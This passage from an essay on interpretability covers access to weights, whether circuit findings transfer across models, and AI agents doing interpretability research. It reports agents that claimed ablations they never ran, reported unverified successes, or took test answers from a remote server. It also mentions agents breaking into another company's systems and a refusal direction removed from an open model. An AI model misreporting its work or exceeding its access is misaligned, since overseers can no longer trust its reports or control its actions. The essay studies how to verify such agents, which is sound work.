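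Published weights also leave out much of what a developer's staff can see. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its later training data and code as well as its weights. Goodfire used the data and code to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then test targeted fixes. Researchers can't do this when a developer publishes only the weights.

### Theft, misuse and replication

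Companies have good reasons not to share the weights of their best models. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and whoever has it can run it without the developer's monitoring. White-box access also makes misuse easier. Macar and colleagues removed the direction for refusing requests from Gemma 3 27B to study introspection, and someone else could do the same to a stronger model to get help with an attack. These concerns are especially serious for a model whose agents have already broken into another company's systems.

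These are reasons to control copies of the weights, but researchers can do a lot without their own copy. They can work on the developer's premises, as OpenAI's partners do, or send code for the developer to run. A developer could also release activations from selected transcripts, which outsiders could use to train probes and check published claims about what the model represents. They could not steer or ablate anything, because that requires running the rest of the network. Even activations could reveal private text or trade secrets, so someone would still have to choose the transcripts carefully.

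Replication is the harder problem. When many teams analysed the same brain scans in 2020, they reached different results, which nobody would have known if only one team had received the data. Likewise, if a developer invites only one interpretability company to study a model, nobody can tell whether another team would reach different results. It could invite a second team to examine the same saved version with its own methods, without any more copies of the weights leaving the developer's premises. The developer would spend time and give up some secrecy, but this would add much less risk of theft than publishing the model.

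### Open models as substitutes

As a partial solution for closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations instead. If researchers gave the July transcripts to Qwen3-32B and a deception probe became active, they would learn that the text contains signs of deception that Qwen3-32B can detect. This could help them find important passages among billions of tokens, but it would not show what OpenAI's model computed before it wrote those passages. If OpenAI's model had a reason it never wrote down, Qwen3-32B could at best infer it from the text, as a human reader would.

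GPT-5.6 Sol would be a closer substitute, because it is similar in scale to the research model and was also involved in the incident. But it was trained differently, and outsiders can't read its activations either.

Open models are more useful for developing methods and testing explanations. Hong found emotion vectors in a small Llama model much like those in Claude, so a team could practise on the open model first. Specific mechanisms are less likely to carry over from one model to another. Gemma-3-27B uses the end of a line to plan a rhyme, but Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, does not seem to.

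OpenAI believes the agents learned to contact one another from training that rewarded them for working together through an official tool. Academics could test this by giving an open model similar training, then comparing copies of it with copies without that training in a sealed simulation that includes some impossible tasks. If only the trained copies began to contact one another, OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible. Other groups could repeat the experiment. Finding out whether the research model itself worked that way would require access to its weights.

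## Whether findings on one model hold for the next

Even researchers with full access can only study models that already exist. The third of the four premises behind studying them now is that some findings will still hold for stronger models. How safe that assumption is depends on what has to carry over. It could be a particular component, such as one attention head; an algorithm that several components carry out together; a kind of representation, such as a direction for an emotion; or only the research method, which people would apply again to each new model.

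Findings about a particular component are the least likely to carry over. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 in layer 3 of one model has no special relation to head 1 in layer 3 of another, even if both models have the same design and training data.

### When a head appears, and where

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. The components may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit in the same place, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region in the space of possible weights. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells across animals by their function, timing, connections and active genes, even though individual circuits vary.

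Trott tested timing and place on 1-back heads, which are attention heads that mostly attend to the token just before the current one. The test used Pythia models of four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. For each size there were nine copies that differed in their random seed, which determines a model's starting weights, among other things. Trott ran 16 saved versions of each copy on short stories and scored every head by

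R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i,i−1) is the share of its attention that token i gives to the previous token. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, R is 0.7.

Strong 1-back heads tended to appear at about the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or some 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in their highest scores. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher scores. The heads' location varied much more than their timing. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and in layer 4 in others, and there was little consistency across model sizes.

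The higher scores of larger models may partly be an artefact, because Trott used the best head in each model and larger models have more heads to choose from. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' predictions depend on them. 1-back heads are an easy case, chosen for that reason, since almost any language model benefits from knowing the previous token. If even these heads had failed to recur, that would have been strong evidence against the premise. Their recurrence is much weaker evidence that something like recognising a test, which training may or may not produce, would also recur.

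Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small model designs and matched every attention head with the most similar one in the same layer of each of the other copies. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were usually the least stable, and deeper models varied more between copies.

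The residual stream, to which all the heads add their results, was steadier than the heads. That is encouraging for probes and steering vectors, which mostly work on the residual stream. But the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because Bali and colleagues used a more lenient similarity measure for the residual stream, one that ignores rotations.

They also found that a small change in training can affect how much recurs from one copy of a model to another. When they switched to an optimiser that shrinks the weights a little at every step, the heads in deeper models became much more consistent between copies, and the models predicted text about as well as before. Two developers could therefore train equally good models, but findings on one would hold better for its successors than findings on the other.

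### The same algorithm with different parts

Algorithms seem to stay the same more than the components that carry them out. Hu and colleagues cite 2024 research by Tigges and others and by Merullo and others, in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes while the components changed. One much-studied behaviour is indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The Pythia models appear to use the same method for this at every size, and two sizes of GPT-2 share a different method.

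Comparing circuits component by component can therefore make two models look more different than they are. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed that the same problem can arise within one model. They used a simple copying task in which the model has to produce "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They ran an automated circuit search on five Pythia models, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others, and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

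The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections from those for common tokens, as if the model had a separate mechanism for each. But connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. In a separate test on small models that did use two different rules, the same procedure detected the difference, so the method can detect such differences in at least some cases.

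Before claiming that a new model works differently from an old one, researchers should search the old model several times and measure how much the circuits they find vary, as a baseline.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to decide whether two models use the same algorithm without saying what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If its own variant is closer in a share p of the comparisons, the score is

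1 − |2p − 1|.

When the two models use the same algorithm, neither should be consistently closer, so p is near 0.5 and the score is near 1. If the variant is closer 90% of the time, the score is 0.2, and if it is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 small transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

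Sun and Toneva then turned to indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families, but only 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B came out as equivalent, although the second is more than 17 times as large. They conclude that interpreting the smaller model would be enough for this task. The third premise requires this kind of result. However, to make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components were in each model's circuit, and they took this from earlier studies. On a new frontier model, someone would have to find the circuit first.

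A theory of how training shapes networks might one day predict which findings will recur in the next model before anyone trains it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and their evidence includes the similar representations found in different models. They hope the theory will be to interpretability what physics is to biology. But it concentrates on broad averages, while safety researchers often care about rare behaviour in one model.

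### Where findings stop holding

Some findings do not even hold for new inputs to the same model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which the best-known circuit for indirect object identification failed systematically on some harmless inputs. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 varied passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. If a label is wrong for much ordinary text, applying it to the same head in the next model would repeat the mistake.

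Changes in size, design and training can also alter which mechanisms a model contains, as Cammarata's work on image networks and the rhyme studies of Gemma and Qwen showed. New abilities are harder to prepare for. For example, the mechanisms behind Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning may have no counterpart in earlier Claude models.

Most of the evidence for transfer comes from models with fewer than 3 billion weights, which often share a design and training data. Anthropic came closest to testing transfer across generations of a frontier model when it repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The general finding that the model plans its rhyme carried over from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the details of how to intervene apparently did not. Developers have the weights of both their old and new models, so they could run many more such comparisons.

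### Five months for one model

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published its study of the model's circuits in March 2025. It has since replaced the model several times. Some of the most careful tests of the rhyme result on open models did not appear until 2026. By then, anyone who wanted to apply the result to a current Claude model had to ask whether it still held.

Five months is also longer than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to keep a new model out of AI research. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic was developing the method as well as using it. A second study could reuse the method and would need only a new transcoder and new graphs. Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release with quicker methods, so there was no delay. But it used those methods to answer a narrower question about tests, and did not trace how the model reaches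 its answers.

In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues wrote that if mechanisms mostly did not recur across models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". If AI agents could analyse each new model within days, it would matter much less whether old findings carry over. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of what makes models alike to compare the separate results.

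### What AI agents can do

Agents can already do most of the work. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave their system one claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the papers or their code, and had it design and run experiments to test each one. Human experts scored the results at 83% for experimental design, 86.5% for analysis, 87% for the use of data and 92% for execution. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower. Part of the difference came from the system's library of 32 interpretability methods with instructions. In one steering experiment, Claude Code used a simpler method than the one required and did not tune its strength.

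The system also does its own research. It found an attention head in Pythia-1B that the model needs in order to report what someone else believes. Removing the head cut accuracy on questions about those beliefs from 86% to 34%, but the model still answered 71% of questions about the facts themselves correctly.

Testing a claim is easier than finding one, because the agent already knows where to look. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) made agents search for themselves. It gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings. For each concept, the agent had to find the best match among 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The agent could write its own test sentences and see which features responded.

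| What the score measures | Features chosen by experts | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| How prominent the feature is on the right texts | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| How well it separates the right texts from others | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| How much steering with it brings out the concept | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The experts score 100 for prominence by definition because Tan and colleagues scored the agents relative to the experts. In the other two rows, agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that responds to a concept, but much worse at finding one that influences what the model writes.

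The agents often designed good experiments. Claude Opus 5 found that a candidate feature for cats also fired on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", worked out that it was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it. But it sometimes misread its own results. It chose a feature for Portuguese that responded more strongly to the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81), and steering with that feature had no effect. Scores rose with the underlying models' general ability (a rank correlation of 0.80), so newer models will probably do better.

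Explaining a whole circuit is harder than finding one feature. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening. They ran it on 84 small transformers with known circuits, then on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

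| Model behind the agent | Small transformers: component type correct | Small transformers: overall task correct | Agent's code ran without error | Llama-3-8B: components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |

The agents usually proposed sensible ideas but failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed. Gemini did best at naming the overall task in the small transformers and worst by far on Llama, where it often treated a component as a cause only because its output resembled the answer. One circuit is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent's good score on small artificial models is a poor predictor of how it will do on a real one.

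Errors also compound. If an agent classifies each component correctly 79% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten components of a circuit right only about 9% of the time.

### Checking what the agents report

When agents run the experiments, people become the bottleneck again if they have to check the results. According to *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, this was already happening in 2025. The talk also describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an agent that reported success on all eight tasks, none of which passed verification. Anthropic found that Claude could cheat in research by taking test answers from a remote server and reporting only its best results. The company had another Claude model search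 about 1,600 transcripts for such behaviour.

An agent can also reach the right answer without evidence. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of their small circuits without prescribing a procedure. It named the overall task correctly as often as their own agent did, so grading only the answers would have shown no difference between them. But Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four others it guessed from the examples without loading the model.

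Haklay and colleagues met a related problem when they compared an agent's analyses of six circuits with published human ones. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, did fairly well. But when they asked the model about indirect object identification, it listed the components of the published circuit from memory, including their layers and numbers. It had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. To see how much it relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely fell until the scrambled share exceeded about 70%, then dropped sharply. So it used the evidence, but it may have used its memory too. An agent studying a new frontier model would have no published answer to remember, and the people checking its work would have none to compare it with.

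Using other AI models as judges helps with the volume of work, though they may be less strict than human experts. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, AI judges ranked the systems in the same order as human experts but found smaller differences between them, perhaps because the AI judges missed subtle mistakes in method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two research projects, running hundreds of experiments without help. A human expert who reviewed one project objected that it made "a huge leap" from too few experiments to a general conclusion.

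Researchers could mix circuits with known answers with the ones under study to estimate how often an agent is wrong, although Gemini's results show that the known circuits would have to resemble the others closely. They can also test an agent's claims on the model itself. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. Haklay and colleagues tried this on five of their circuits. The experts' groupings of heads did better than random ones in all five, and the agent's groupings fell between the two on average. The test works without a human answer to compare with, but it shows only whether heads belong together, not whether the agent has described their job correctly.
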